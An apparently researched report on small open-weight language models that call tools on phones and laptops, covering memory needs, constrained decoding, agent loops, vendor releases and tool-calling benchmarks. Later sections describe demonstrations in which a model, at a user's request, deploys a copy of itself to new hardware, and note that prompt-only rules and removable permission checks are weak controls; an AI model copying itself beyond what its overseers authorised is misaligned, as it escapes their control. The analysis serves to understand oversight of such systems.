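# Small open-weight models that call tools on phones and laptops

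## How a model on a phone or laptop calls a tool

A language model is a program that continues text. Most people use one through an app that sends their words to a data centre and brings back a reply. Since about 2023, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba and others have also published smaller models that anyone can download and then run on a phone or laptop, even offline. If the prompt lists functions that another program offers, such as setting an alarm, searching the web or sending an email, many of these small models can write a request for one of them, which the other program can then carry out. Engineers call this tool calling, or function calling.

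### What sits on the device

A user who downloads a model gets mostly a very large file of numbers. These are the model's parameters, or weights, which training adjusted little by little until the model predicted text well. A model is open-weight when its developer lets anyone download that file. Google, for instance, offers its Gemma models on Kaggle and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share models, and lets people adapt them and use them commercially. A downloaded copy works without Google's servers.

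A separate program, the runtime, loads the model's parameters and does the arithmetic. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In an example from the documentation of LLGuidance, a software library from Microsoft Research, a 39-character line of data breaks into 12 tokens, three of them for the word "ULTIMATE". A model's vocabulary typically contains between 32,000 and 256,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The runtime picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model generates a tool call one token at a time, like any other text.

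The parameters have to fit in the device's memory, and the sum is simple:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 4 billion parameters needs 8 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, the default precision for Gemma. Many phones have only 8 GB in total. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, in effect rounding it. At 4 bits, the same model needs 2 GB.

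| Parameters | 16 bits | 4 bits | 1.125 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 2 GB | 0.6 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | 3.8 GB |

The odd figure in the last column comes from a PrismML model. *Announcing Bonsai 27B* describes a version of a 27-billion-parameter model in which every parameter is either −1 or +1. Each group of parameters also has a 16-bit scaling factor, which adds an average of an eighth of a bit per parameter. PrismML says the file is 3.9 GB, small enough for an iPhone 17 Pro. It also says "a good 4-bit build" of such a model is 18 GB, compared with 13.5 GB in the table. That is more than 5 bits per parameter, presumably because builders leave some sensitive parts at higher precision.

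Google says that models rounded to lower precision are generally less capable, though they may still be good enough for a given task. It tries to limit the loss by simulating the rounding during training, so that the model learns to compensate for it.

Parameter counts in model names can mean different things. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token. Google's 26B A4B activates about 4 billion parameters per token, but all 26 billion have to be in memory, so a 4-bit copy still needs about 14 GB. Other models have a large share of their parameters in lookup tables. According to AI Engineer's *Tiny LLMs and on-device agents with LiteRT-LM* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Google's Cormac Brick, the runtime can leave those tables in storage and read only the few rows the current token needs. Google labels such models by their "effective" parameters, roughly the part that has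 to stay in memory.

The conversation also takes up memory. The runtime stores intermediate results for every token so far to avoid recomputing them, and this store, called the KV cache, grows with the conversation. University of Virginia's *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements* estimates that a 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs 2.4 GB for the weights (half a byte per parameter, plus a fifth for overhead) and 0.4 GB for the cache at 4,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens the cache reaches 11.6 GB, nearly five times the weights. The estimates for a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits are 16.2 GB for the weights, plus 1.4 GB for the cache at 4,000 tokens or 11.2 GB at 32,000. These are planning figures, and developers keep finding ways to reduce them; Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* describes compressing the cache along with the weights. But the cache still grows with the conversation, so a phone that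 handles a short request easily may run out of memory in a long session. Sessions with tools get long because every tool description and result takes up tokens.

### One request, step by step

Suppose someone says "turn on the flashlight" to a phone. Google's *Fine-tune FunctionGemma 270M for Mobile Actions* uses that very request. FunctionGemma is a model with only 270 million parameters that Google trained for function calling. (At 8 bits the memory sum gives 270 MB; Google's model card, in a copy that Unsloth hosts, lists the file at 288 MB and the peak memory in use at 551 MB.)

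The app first writes a prompt containing the date and time and a description of each available function. Google's demonstration has seven functions: flashlight on, flashlight off, create a contact, send an email, show a place on the map, open the Wi-Fi settings and create a calendar event. Each description consists of the function's name, a sentence on what it does, and its arguments. For example, the map function is named `show_map`, is described as "Shows a location on the map", and takes one required piece of text, the place to look for. Special tokens separate the descriptions from ordinary text, and the user's words come after them.

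The wording of a function's description can affect whether the model calls it. Google's *FunctionGemma formatting and best practices* gives the example of a user who asks whether it is cold in Paris. If the description says only that the function gets the current temperature at a location, the model may not connect "cold" with the function and may reply that it cannot provide weather information. If the description also says that the function can show whether a place is hot or cold, the model calls it correctly.

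Next the model writes the call as a short piece of text. In Google's weather example, it amounts to `call:get_current_weather{location:Tokyo, Japan}` between two markers. Turning on a flashlight takes no arguments, so that call would be little more than a name and an empty pair of braces. Writing the call does not itself turn on the flashlight.

According to LiteRT-LM's *Tool Use*, part of the documentation for Google's runtime for phones and other devices, the runtime detects that this text is a tool call rather than an answer and parses it into a structured object with a name and arguments. The app then looks up the name in its own table of functions; if there is no match, the sample code returns the error "Tool not found". Google's *Full function calling sequence with FunctionGemma* tells developers always to validate names and arguments before execution, and warns them against code that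 runs whatever function name the model writes. Looking up the name catches a call to a function that doesn't exist, but not a call to "flashlight off" when the user wanted "flashlight on", since both are in the table.

If the call passes, the app executes it with the permissions the operating system has granted the app, since the model has no access to the phone of its own. The app then adds the result to the conversation as a new message, and the model continues with either a sentence for the user or another call. In FunctionGemma's format, the marker that opens a tool's result also signals the runtime to stop generating. Without that stop, the model could carry on and write a made-up result itself.

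### Valid format and the right tool

Small models often garble the call. They leave out a required field, or write a price as text where the app expects a number. Constrained decoding cures this. At each step the runtime works out which tokens could legally come next under the rules of the format, and sets the probability of every other token to zero. If *A* is the set of allowed tokens and *p(t)* the model's original probability for token *t*, the new probability is

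*p′(t)* = *p(t)* ÷ (sum of *p(a)* over all *a* in *A*)

for an allowed token, and zero for the rest. Where the format demands a whole number, for instance, the token "103" stays and "and" goes. The rules can also include the list of permitted tools, in which case the model cannot name a function that isn't there. Brick said in the talk that AI Engineer wrote up that this helps models of around 2 billion parameters a good deal, and much larger ones less.

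As the formula shows, the method only rescales the model's existing preferences among the allowed options. It adds no information about which option is correct. For example, when no tool fits a request, the model might put 90% probability on a plain-language refusal, 6% on "flashlight off" and 4% on all the other tool calls combined (treating each option as a single token for simplicity). Allowing only tool calls would raise "flashlight off" to 60%.

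*XGrammar-2* (2026), which presents one of the faster systems for constrained decoding, reports results on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard set of tool-calling problems. Without constrained decoding, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B (about 1 billion parameters) wrote output in the right format 22% of the time and a correct call 6% of the time. Constrained decoding raised these figures to 100% and 33%, so two thirds of the model's calls were in the right format but still wrong. For the 3-billion-parameter version, it raised correct calls from 33% to 78%.

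The gains from enforcing a format come from repairing broken output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcement did not improve correctness for models whose format was already valid. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) shows errors that remain under the constraint, including on a task that required a web search and then an email. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote only the search call, with or without the constraint, and this output was valid because the format required at least one call. Llama-3.2-1B produced both calls under the constraint, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan's test has only 14 tasks, all handmade, so its percentages deserve less weight than these examples.

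A constraint can even make a model worse at abstention, which means calling no tool when none fits. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested three Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, in English and Korean, on 200 requests that one of ten tools fitted and 200 that none did. The constraint allowed only the ten tool names and "None", so the models could still decline. Compared with free generation, the constrained models chose the right tool more often in all six combinations of model and language. They declined correctly less often in four, by 29.5 percentage points in the worst case, with no clear change in the other two. Lee also measured the constraint separately from the one-line output limit that usually comes with it, which leaves no room for an explanation. The two sometimes had opposite effects. For the smallest model in Korean, the limit lowered correct abstention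 by 20 percentage points and the constraint raised it by 19.5. Constrained decoding therefore doesn't always harm abstention, but a developer who adds it to a small model would do well to check whether the model still declines when no tool fits.

### The loop

The flashlight needed one call. Other requests need several, with each depending on the last. Google's example is to roll a 20-sided die and check whether the result is prime: the second call cannot exist until the first has returned a number. To handle this, the app repeats the steps above. Stripped of detail, the sample code in the LiteRT-LM documentation comes to this:

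```
input = the user's request
repeat:
    reply = run the model on the conversation plus input
    if reply contains no tool call:
        show reply to the user and stop
    input = results of running each tool in reply
```

In this report, an agent is a model in a loop that selects an action, receives the result and selects the next action, with no person approving each step. Liquid AI, which makes small models for devices, says in its *AI Agent Usage Guide* that every agent has the same basic structure. Brick's team uses such a loop on phones to save memory. The model starts with only a one-line summary of each "skill". Its first call fetches the full instructions for the skill it picks, and its next call runs that skill's code.

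The loop is a few lines of ordinary code, separate from the model's weights, that any programmer can write. Often nobody needs to write it, since the command-line program in Google's *LiteRT-LM CLI* runs it automatically. The sample code does not limit the number of rounds or ask the user for permission. A developer can add a limit or a permission request in a line or two, and whoever controls the code on the device can remove them.

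The model's weights determine whether the loop makes progress on a task. Google says it did not train FunctionGemma for chains of dependent calls and expects the model to handle them only to a limited extent without further training. Running FunctionGemma in the loop still produces an agent, though probably a poor one.

Programs can also offer their tools through an open standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. A program uses MCP to describe its tools and data so that any compatible AI app can find and use them.

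### Two meanings of "tool"

The term "tool AI" refers to the AI itself as the tool, rather than to a function it calls, such as the flashlight function. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave an early account of tool AI in a 2012 essay on the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which calculates and displays a good route but leaves the driving to the user. An agent, in his terms, would do the same calculation and then carry out the best action itself. Later writers use "tool AI" more loosely, for AI that answers or assists on request and does not pursue goals by itself.

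An AI that calls tools is not necessarily "tool AI". A model that looks up tomorrow's weather at a user's request and reports it clearly fits the looser definition. A call that controls the flashlight is harder to classify. Under Karnofsky's stricter definition, the app should display the proposed call and wait, but the demonstration app executes it immediately. The model outputs the same text in both cases, so whether the system counts as a tool or an agent can depend entirely on what the surrounding code does with that text.

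A tool-AI restriction would be a law, treaty or policy that permits tool AI but forbids, caps or licenses autonomous agents. It could be hard to enforce on private devices because the same downloaded model can serve as either a tool or an agent, switching between them takes a few lines of code, and the switch can happen on a machine that no company or regulator observes. How much this matters depends on how well models on these devices work as agents and how many copies there are.

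## What developers' documents show about models, frameworks and apps

Anyone with a recent phone can install a free Google app, download a model and ask it to turn on the flashlight or look something up on Wikipedia. On a laptop with enough memory, a few typed commands set up a model that can inspect the machine and start other programs. Developers' announcements, model cards and manuals are good evidence of what each company released, when and on what terms, how large each model is, and which functions the surrounding software makes available to it.

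### Google: from a programmer's library to an agent app

In May 2025 Google released a function-calling library for Android. *On-device small language models with multimodality, RAG, and Function Calling* (Sherwood, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the library connects an app to a model, registers the app's functions, parses the model's reply and calls the function. In the sample app, a patient fills in a medical form by speaking. The app turns the speech into text, and the model picks out the facts and calls a function for each field. All the functions belong to the app, so the model can only fill in that form. A companion library generated synthetic examples for training a model on one app's functions. Google's small model at the time, Gemma 3 1B, took up 529 MB.

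FunctionGemma, the 270-million-parameter model from the flashlight example, followed in December 2025. Google's *FunctionGemma* proposes using it either alone for simple offline commands or to handle common commands and pass harder ones to a larger model, such as Gemma 3 27B. Google recommends it to developers who have a fixed set of actions and are ready to fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 58% to 85% on Google's own test. The model also runs in non-Google software, including llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio.

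By February 2026, people could try function calling on Android phones and iPhones in an app called Google AI Edge Gallery. *On-Device Function Calling in Google AI Edge Gallery* (Zheng, Ferev and Law, 2026) describes two demonstrations. Mobile Actions turns a spoken or typed command into a call to the operating system or another app. Tiny Garden is a game in which "Plant sunflowers in the top row and water them" becomes separate calls to plant and water particular squares. Developers could replace the supplied model with one they had fine-tuned on their own functions.

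Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026, with two versions for phones, E2B and E4B, where E stands for effective parameters. Google's *Bring state-of-the-art agentic skills to the edge with Gemma 4* (2026) says the model can plan in multiple steps and act autonomously "without specialized fine-tuning", whereas FunctionGemma needed training for each app. The Gallery app gained a feature called Agent Skills, in which the model selects a skill, runs it and uses the result. The model runs on the device, but a skill that queries Wikipedia has to send the query over the internet, even though Google describes these workflows as running entirely on the device.

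In May 2026 the Android app added experimental support for MCP, the open standard through which programs offer their tools. According to Pang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *A Smarter Google AI Edge Gallery*, the user enters a server's address, and the app copies that server's tool descriptions into the model's prompt. The model, running on the phone, picks a tool and writes the call. The server, which may be a home computer or a machine in a data centre, carries it out. Google's examples are searching a calendar or an inbox, asking for travel times and fetching a web page. Pang and colleagues advise developers to keep tool descriptions and results short, because the model can take in less text than a large model on a server.

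The same update let the model schedule reminders, such as one to log a mood at 10 every night. Each reminder is an ordinary notification, and the model starts work only when the user taps it. As shipped, the app therefore needs a person to start each session, though the model may then take several steps.

Google added a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model for laptops in June. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) says it is intended for machines with 16 GB of memory. Other Gemma 4 models process images in a separate network before passing them to the language model, and the phone versions have another for sound. Google's *Gemma 4 12B the developer guide* says these extra networks add delay and fragment memory, so the 12B handles everything in one network. McCullough (2026), in *Gemma 4*, describes Gemma 4 running on programmers' own computers inside Android Studio, Google's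 program for writing Android apps, where it can build a whole app or apply fixes one after another.

Google released a version of E2B in July for the neural-network processor in its Pixel chips. Bonggolto (2026), in *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone*, links this version to offline use of smart-home control and Mobile Actions. Gemma 4 still seems to be the current generation at the end of the year. In December, Razzaq (2026), in *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*, reported a new Google model for biologists that builds on Gemma 4.

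### A model inside the app or a model inside the phone

One way for an Android developer to add a language model to an app is to choose an open-weight model, add a runtime such as LiteRT-LM, and have the app download the model file. Android keeps each app's private files separate, so two apps that use the same model this way will normally each store a copy.

The other way is AICore, a part of Android that holds a single model shared by all the apps on the phone. The app contains no weights and instead sends a prompt through the Prompt API, a Google programming interface, and receives text. Whether the model is available depends on the phone, so Google's sample code checks first, and the developer has to decide what the app does if it isn't.

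When Google opened a preview of Gemma 4 in AICore in April 2026, the preview lacked tool calling, which the Gallery app already had. Google listed it among the features it would add to the Prompt API later, together with system prompts and structured output. Developers could still work around the gap. One of Google's example prompts asks the model when to send a reminder for an event, and the model returns a date and time. A few lines of ordinary code could use that reply to set the reminder.

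The preview let developers prepare for Gemini Nano 4, the model that AICore supplies to finished apps. According to McCullough, Google based Nano 4 on Gemma 4 and optimised it for Android phones. Google says that apps written for the preview will work with Nano 4 unchanged. The first Nano had 1.8 billion parameters, the second had 3.25 billion, and the third and fourth have up to roughly 4 billion (Oberoi, 2026, *Meta's latest AI model wants to live on your PC*).

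Gemma 4 and Gemini Nano 4 are therefore closely related, but only Gemma 4 is open-weight. Google supplies Nano through its own service in the operating system and doesn't offer the weights for general download. It can update or withdraw Nano on phones, but not a copy of Gemma 4 that someone has saved to a laptop.

Nano 4 is also available on fewer devices. It arrived in July 2026 on Samsung's new folding phones (Webtekno, *Gemini Nano 4, Samsung'un Yeni Katlanabilir Telefonlarıyla Birlikte Kullanıma Sunuldu*). By late August Google listed seven supported phones, four Pixel 11 models and three Samsung foldables (Keverenge, 2026, *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?*). The setting that lets developers try preview models reached the Pixel 11 only in November (石井, 2026, *Pixel 11「Gemini Nano 4（プレビュー）」ついに展開*). An app with its own model is not limited to the phones on Google's list. When Google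 announced the preview, it told people whose phones lacked AICore to test the same models in the Gallery app.

### Meta: from phone models to a 30-billion-parameter agent

Meta's phone-sized models are older, dating from September 2024, when it released Llama 3.2 in versions of about 1 and 3 billion parameters. Meta said both could call tools. These are the Llama models whose malformed calls were so often repaired by constrained decoding. Meta pointed developers to ExecuTorch, a runtime from the PyTorch project, for running the models on phones. ExecuTorch converts a model into a file that a device can execute without the usual research software. Meta released quantized versions of the models a month later.

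Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, is nearly ten times as large as the bigger of the two. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* lists 29.6 billion parameters and describes the model as "purpose-built for autonomous agentic tasks on consumer hardware". Meta distilled it from a larger model, Muse Spark, which means that it trained Glimmer on Spark's output. According to Oberoi, Glimmer would need more than 55 GB at full precision. Meta offers a 16.8 GB file for machines with 24 GB of graphics memory and a 19.7 GB file for those with 32 GB.

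Meta's new open-weight agent, Muse Glimmer, needs an expensive computer and won't run on phones or most laptops. Notebookcheck's *Meta Muse Glimmer runs offline on one GPU* lists two of Nvidia's most powerful consumer graphics cards and Macs with Apple's M4 Max chip as suitable hardware. Meta's models for ordinary phones date from 2024.

Long sessions cost Muse Glimmer unusually little memory. Raschka, in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, puts its cache at 52 KiB per token (a KiB is 1,024 bytes), compared with 64 KiB for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 and 840 KiB for Gemma 4 31B. Even this overstates how fast the cache grows. As PyTorch explains, only 13 of the model's 52 layers use the whole conversation. The other 39 use a sliding window, which Meta sets at the latest 2,048 tokens. If the runtime discards what has left the window, then for a conversation of *n* tokens longer than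 that,

cache ≈ 13 KiB × *n* + 39 KiB × 2,048

At 131,072 tokens, the length Meta trained the model for, this comes to about 1.8 GB. The estimate for the much smaller Gemma 3 4B at a similar length was 11.6 GB. Agents benefit more from this saving than chatbots because their sessions are longer.

Meta says the model can issue several tool calls in one turn, and can diagnose a failed call and try again. According to Meta's instructions, the model ends each message with one marker and its whole turn with another, so a program that stops at the first marker cuts off any further calls. If the model runs out of room while reasoning, the software reports no error and the user gets no answer.

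In the card's section on risk, Meta recommends deploying the model with additional guardrails. Meta tested for chemical and biological risk, but inferred the ratings for cyberattacks and loss of control from the fact that Muse Glimmer is generally weaker than Muse Spark. The inference is reasonable, but it is little help in predicting what people might do with a model that, unlike Muse Spark, they can modify and run unobserved.

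### Alibaba, Microsoft and Apple

Alibaba's Qwen models cover the range of sizes most evenly. Beebom's *China's Alibaba Dunks on Meta with New Qwen 3 AI Models* lists six Qwen3 models from April 2025 that use all their parameters for every token, ranging from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, and notes that Alibaba improved their support for MCP. The next generation, Qwen3.5, also starts below 1 billion parameters, according to *Alibaba's latest flagship models are open-weights MoE performers*. Of the four families here, Qwen therefore offers the widest choice for phones with little memory.

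For laptops, Alibaba prefers models that have many parameters but use only a small share of them for each token. Alibaba Cloud describes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from April 2026, as having 35 billion parameters, with 3 billion active per token. This design suits a machine with plenty of memory and a modest processor. Alibaba Cloud also advertises that the model works with coding agents including OpenClaw, Claude Code and its own Qwen Code. Qwen4-35B-A3B followed in December 2026, and its name indicates the same split. Alibaba also maintains MNN, an open-source runtime for phones, so like Google it offers both the weights and software to run them.

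Microsoft released Phi-4-mini in February 2025. It has 3.8 billion parameters and supports function calling. In August 2026, Oberoi still gave it as the obvious example in a list of models that run locally. Developers can run it through Foundry Local, a Microsoft program that downloads a version suited to the computer's processor and makes it available to other software on the same machine. Much as with AICore, apps on Copilot+ PCs, a class of Windows computers, can share Phi Silica, a small model that comes with the system.

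Apple's main framework for developers, Foundation Models, does not support any of these models. As introduced in 2025, it gives apps access to a model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple supplies with its devices. A developer writes the tools in Swift, Apple's programming language, and the framework provides the loop. For open weights, Apple has a separate open-source library called MLX, which does the arithmetic efficiently on Apple's chips. Google names MLX as one way to run FunctionGemma, and PyTorch uses it to run Muse Glimmer on Macs. With MLX, other software provides the tools and the loop, so a developer can supply any tools that the operating system permits.

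### Sizes and terms

The table lists the main models. Developers don't always publish a file size or memory requirement, so the figures marked with an asterisk are estimates for a 4-bit copy. The memory estimates include an extra 20% for overhead but not the memory needed to hold the conversation.

| Model | Parameters | Quantized size | Memory needed | Licence | Tool support the developer claims |
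|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunctionGemma | 270 million | 288 MB | 551 MB | Gemma terms | Function calling, best after fine-tuning |
| Gemma 4 E2B | about 2 billion effective | 2.54 GB | under 1.5 GB on some devices | Apache 2.0 | Multi-step skills, MCP |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | 6 GB* | 16 GB laptop | Apache 2.0 | Tool calling, as for all Gemma 4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2 billion | 0.6 GB* | 0.7 GB* | Llama licence | Tool calling |
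| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 billion | 1.6 GB* | 1.9 GB* | Llama licence | Tool calling |
| Muse Glimmer | 29.6 billion | 16.8 or 19.7 GB | 24 or 32 GB of graphics memory | Apache 2.0 | Several calls per turn, retries after errors |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 1.9 GB* | 2.3 GB* | MIT | Function calling |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2 GB* | 2.4 GB* | Apache 2.0 | Agent use, MCP |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion, 3 billion active | 17.5 GB* | 21 GB* | Apache 2.0 | Works with coding agents |

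Gemma 4 E2B can run in less memory than its file size because its lookup tables can stay in storage. LiteRT-LM supports both 2-bit and 4-bit weights.

The licence column shows a change in terms. Google's and Meta's older licences listed prohibited uses, while Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard software licences that let people use, alter and redistribute a work with very few conditions. ndurner, in *Notes on Google Gemma 4*, calls the move to Apache an improvement on the more restrictive Gemma 3 terms, and Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomes the same step at Meta. The change removes a nuisance for developers, along with whatever contractual means the two companies had of objecting to how someone uses a copy.

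### What the tools can reach

Two apps can run the same model file but let it do very different things. PocketPal, an open-source phone app, is mainly a chat program that downloads a model and shows its replies on the screen. If no other code acts on a reply, a bad one can mislead the reader but can't alter a file or send a message.

Willison (2026), in *Google AI Edge Gallery*, found eight skills in Agent Skills on an iPhone, each a small web page. They included a map, a Wikipedia search, a mood tracker and a QR code maker. When he asked for the Castro Theatre in San Francisco, the model called the map skill, which displayed the place. Such a page runs in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that keeps it away from other apps' data, but it can still fetch things from the internet.

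Mobile Actions acts outside the app's sandbox through Android intents, which are standard messages that request an action from the system or another app. Some actions, such as turning on the flashlight, take effect at once. Others open a screen and wait for the user. For example, a request to send an email normally opens a draft in the email app, and the user still has to press "send". Android therefore builds a human check into some actions, even if the app's developer didn't plan one.

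With MCP, the tools may run on another machine. Android's permissions limit what the Gallery app does on the phone, but the server acts with its own permissions. Someone could connect the app to a home computer whose server offers file access or a command line, and a 2-billion-parameter model on the phone would then be choosing commands for that computer. Google's documents don't suggest this arrangement, but nothing in the design that Pang and colleagues describe would prevent it.

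Laptop software mostly passes tool calls to other programs. Ollama runs a model in the background and returns each tool call to the program that sent the prompt, so what the call can reach depends on that program. LM Studio has its own chat window, can connect to MCP servers, and by default asks the user to confirm tool calls. The user can turn off confirmation for a given tool.

Agent programs that can use a shell, the text interface for running commands, give models the widest access to a computer. Meta's page gives instructions for connecting one such program, OpenClaw, to a local copy of Muse Glimmer. The setup command contains an option named `--accept-risk`. Qwen's page for Qwen3-4B gives the same command with only the model's name changed. Qwen3-4B, which is small enough for a phone, can therefore get the same access to a computer as Muse Glimmer, which is seven times its size, and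 the instructions include no test of whether the smaller model can handle that access.

Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes two demonstrations in which a model uses tools to deploy a copy of itself. In the first, OpenClaw starts with Muse Glimmer running on a rented server. When asked to deploy locally, the model inspects the user's hardware, searches Hugging Face for a compressed copy of itself, starts that copy on the user's machine and checks that it responds. In the second, the model sets up a copy of itself on a server. The model follows steps that Hugging Face's staff wrote in an instruction file. The file begins with an instruction to do the work and not explain it.

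The file for the server demonstration also tells the model not to expose passwords, publish private weights or replace an unrelated server. These instructions are part of the prompt, so they work only if the model follows them, unlike restrictions enforced by the operating system or the agent program.

### Reliability and use

A feature list doesn't show how often the features work. Willison tested the app the same week Google announced Agent Skills. He found it fast and useful, but it froze when he typed a follow-up to the map request. This was one incident in a new app, and Google may have fixed it since, but announcements tend to leave out such failures. Webtekno describes Gemini Nano 4 as ordering food and reserving tickets in several steps, but doesn't report how often it completes these tasks correctly.

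When developers publish scores, they choose the tests and the rival models. Raschka observes that Muse Glimmer is mostly ahead of Qwen3.6 in Meta's own results but slightly behind it in an independent index from Artificial Analysis. Meta also reports that its smaller compressed file loses 1% on average over 15 benchmarks. That average could hide a larger loss on one kind of task, and someone planning to let the model run commands would want to know which kind.

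The documents show even less about how people use the models. In August 2026, Google celebrated Gemma's billionth download in Farabet and Lacombe's *Inside the Gemmaverse* (2026). That count may include repeated downloads by automated systems and copies that nobody has run. The developer generally can't see whether a copy in use is answering questions in a chat window or choosing commands for a shell.

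## Tests of a single tool call

In most published tests of small models, a researcher gives the model a request and a list of tools, the model writes a call, and a program compares that call with a reference answer. The tools are often imaginary. Researchers can run thousands of these tests with few resources, which is why so many of the available figures come from them.

### What counts as correct

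*Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* (Rezagholizadeh and Samiee, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to text "I am on my way" to +14165550101 and then call the same number. A test can check whether the software can parse the model's output and whether the model picked the right functions and filled in the right arguments. Some tests also include requests that no tool fits, to see whether the model abstains.

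If the model swapped the last two digits and wrote +14165550110, the output would still parse, the functions would exist and the number would look valid, but the text would go to a stranger. Only a comparison with the reference answer catches this kind of error.

The model got the number right, and the phone sent the text and placed the call, but the answer still failed the test. The model had left out one argument of the phone call, `dial_call`, which the reference answer set to false. Under Rezagholizadeh and Samiee's strict rule, an answer is correct only if the list of functions and every argument match the reference exactly, so omitting `dial_call` is scored the same as texting the wrong number.

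### Phone actions before and after training

Google's Mobile Actions test set consists of English commands for the seven functions in the flashlight demonstration. Google reports that fine-tuning raised FunctionGemma's score on this set from 58% to 85%. It also describes this as a 47% improvement, a relative figure (27 points is 47% of 58). Rezagholizadeh and Samiee tested 961 commands and got 58.8% for the model without fine-tuning and 90.3% for a ready-made Mobile Actions version. The ready-made version may come from a different training run than the one in Google's chart.

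Most of the improvement was in the arguments. The untrained model already named the right functions 86% of the time but got all the arguments right only 59% of the time. Choosing the tool in this set hardly requires a language model. In *Selection Is Retrieval, Abstention Is Not*, Lee (2026) used a search index that compares three-character sequences in the request with those in each tool's description. It picked the right tool for 98.9% of Google's commands.

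Google's seven functions leave out much of what people do with a phone. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee defined fifteen functions, most of them new, including phone calls, text messages, screen brightness, screenshots and opening apps. They had a larger model write about 9,500 examples, roughly 300 for each function and 5,000 that combined several, and a program discarded or repaired any with illegal calls. They held back 965 examples for testing, then trained one copy of FunctionGemma on their own examples and another on both theirs and Google's.

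| Version of FunctionGemma | New set (965 examples) | Google's set (961 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.3% | 58.8% |
| Fine-tuned on Google's examples | 17.2% | 90.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the new examples | 76.5% | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuned on both | 76.5% | 82.3% |

The version trained on both sets scored 8 points lower on Google's commands than the version trained only on those commands, a modest drop given that it also covers the new functions.

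But Google's version did worse on the new set than the model with no fine-tuning. The flashlight results suggest why. The function that turns the flashlight off is called `turn_off_flashlight` in Google's set and `turnOff_light` in the new one. On test items that began with this action, Google's version scored 98% with the first name and 29% with the second, while the model with no fine-tuning scored 80% and 100%. Fine-tuning seems to have tied the action to one function name, so a developer who renames a function may need to train the model again.

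Training on only the new examples had a milder, opposite effect. The overall score on Google's set was almost the same as the untrained model's, but the score on items that began with turning on the flashlight fell from 69% to 48%.

Items that began with a phone call or an email scored zero under the strict rule, even after training, mainly because the model left out `dial_call` or a similar setting for email. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee therefore rescored the answers under a rule that allows these omissions. The score for the version trained on the new examples rose from 76.5% to 100%, and the score for the one trained on both sets rose to 96%.

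The lenient rule is too generous. `dial_call` decides whether the phone places the call or only shows the number on the dial pad, and the reference answers contain both values. If the model always omits it, the app always uses false, which made the phone place the call in the example above. A user who only wanted to see the number would end up calling someone. The rule also lets the model omit any optional argument, including the text of a text message, so a blank message to the right person would pass. The share of commands that would have worked is probably between the two scores.

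The new test is also easy in other ways. The same larger model wrote the training and test examples, so their wording is similar. Every test command has a function that fits, so the test can't measure whether a model correctly makes no call when none does. The scores come from the models at full precision, whereas the version on the phone stores its parameters in 8 bits.

### General models under 2 billion parameters

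In *Beyond Fluent Generation*, Shahriar and Mastoi (2026) tested five models without extra training, on an ordinary processor rather than a graphics card. They wrote 100 prompts, 20 for each of five imaginary tools: weather, web search, a calculator, email and a to-do list. Each prompt named the tool and gave every value, so the model only had to copy them into JSON, a standard text format for structured data. Shahriar and Mastoi call this "MCP-style" tool calling because the output resembles an MCP request, but the test used no MCP server.

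Every prompt was run twice, once with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and once with sampling, which draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities.

| Model | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 72% | 32% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat | 0% | 7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 3% |
| Phi-1.5 (1.4 billion) | 0% | 0% |

Shahriar and Mastoi's program removed any text around the JSON before checking it, which raised these figures. Only five of the 1,000 complete outputs were valid JSON as the model wrote them.

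In 588 of the 658 failures, the program could not recover valid JSON from the output. With greedy decoding, the larger Qwen model failed all 20 weather prompts this way, but every call the program could read from it was correct. Shahriar and Mastoi did not use constrained decoding, which is designed to fix this kind of failure.

The tests also did not use chat templates, the markers placed around each message in a chat model's training data. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and only TinyLlama is explicitly tuned for chat. Phi-1.5's score of zero is therefore almost no evidence of how Phi-4-mini would perform. The more useful result is that Qwen2.5-0.5B's score fell from 72% to 32% when only the decoding method changed. A tool-calling score applies to a model with particular settings, and a user who changes those settings may get a very different score.

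### Choosing a tool and choosing none

An assistant also has to recognise when none of its tools can handle a request. Lee tested this separately from the choice of tool, using 70 actions that a device could carry out locally. He wrote 300 requests in both Korean and English, 600 in all. For 330 of them, the right answer was one of the actions. About half of these used words close to the action's description, and the rest paraphrased it. Another 60 lacked a necessary detail that the assistant should ask for, and 60 were small talk. The remaining 150 needed an outside service or something else the device couldn't do.

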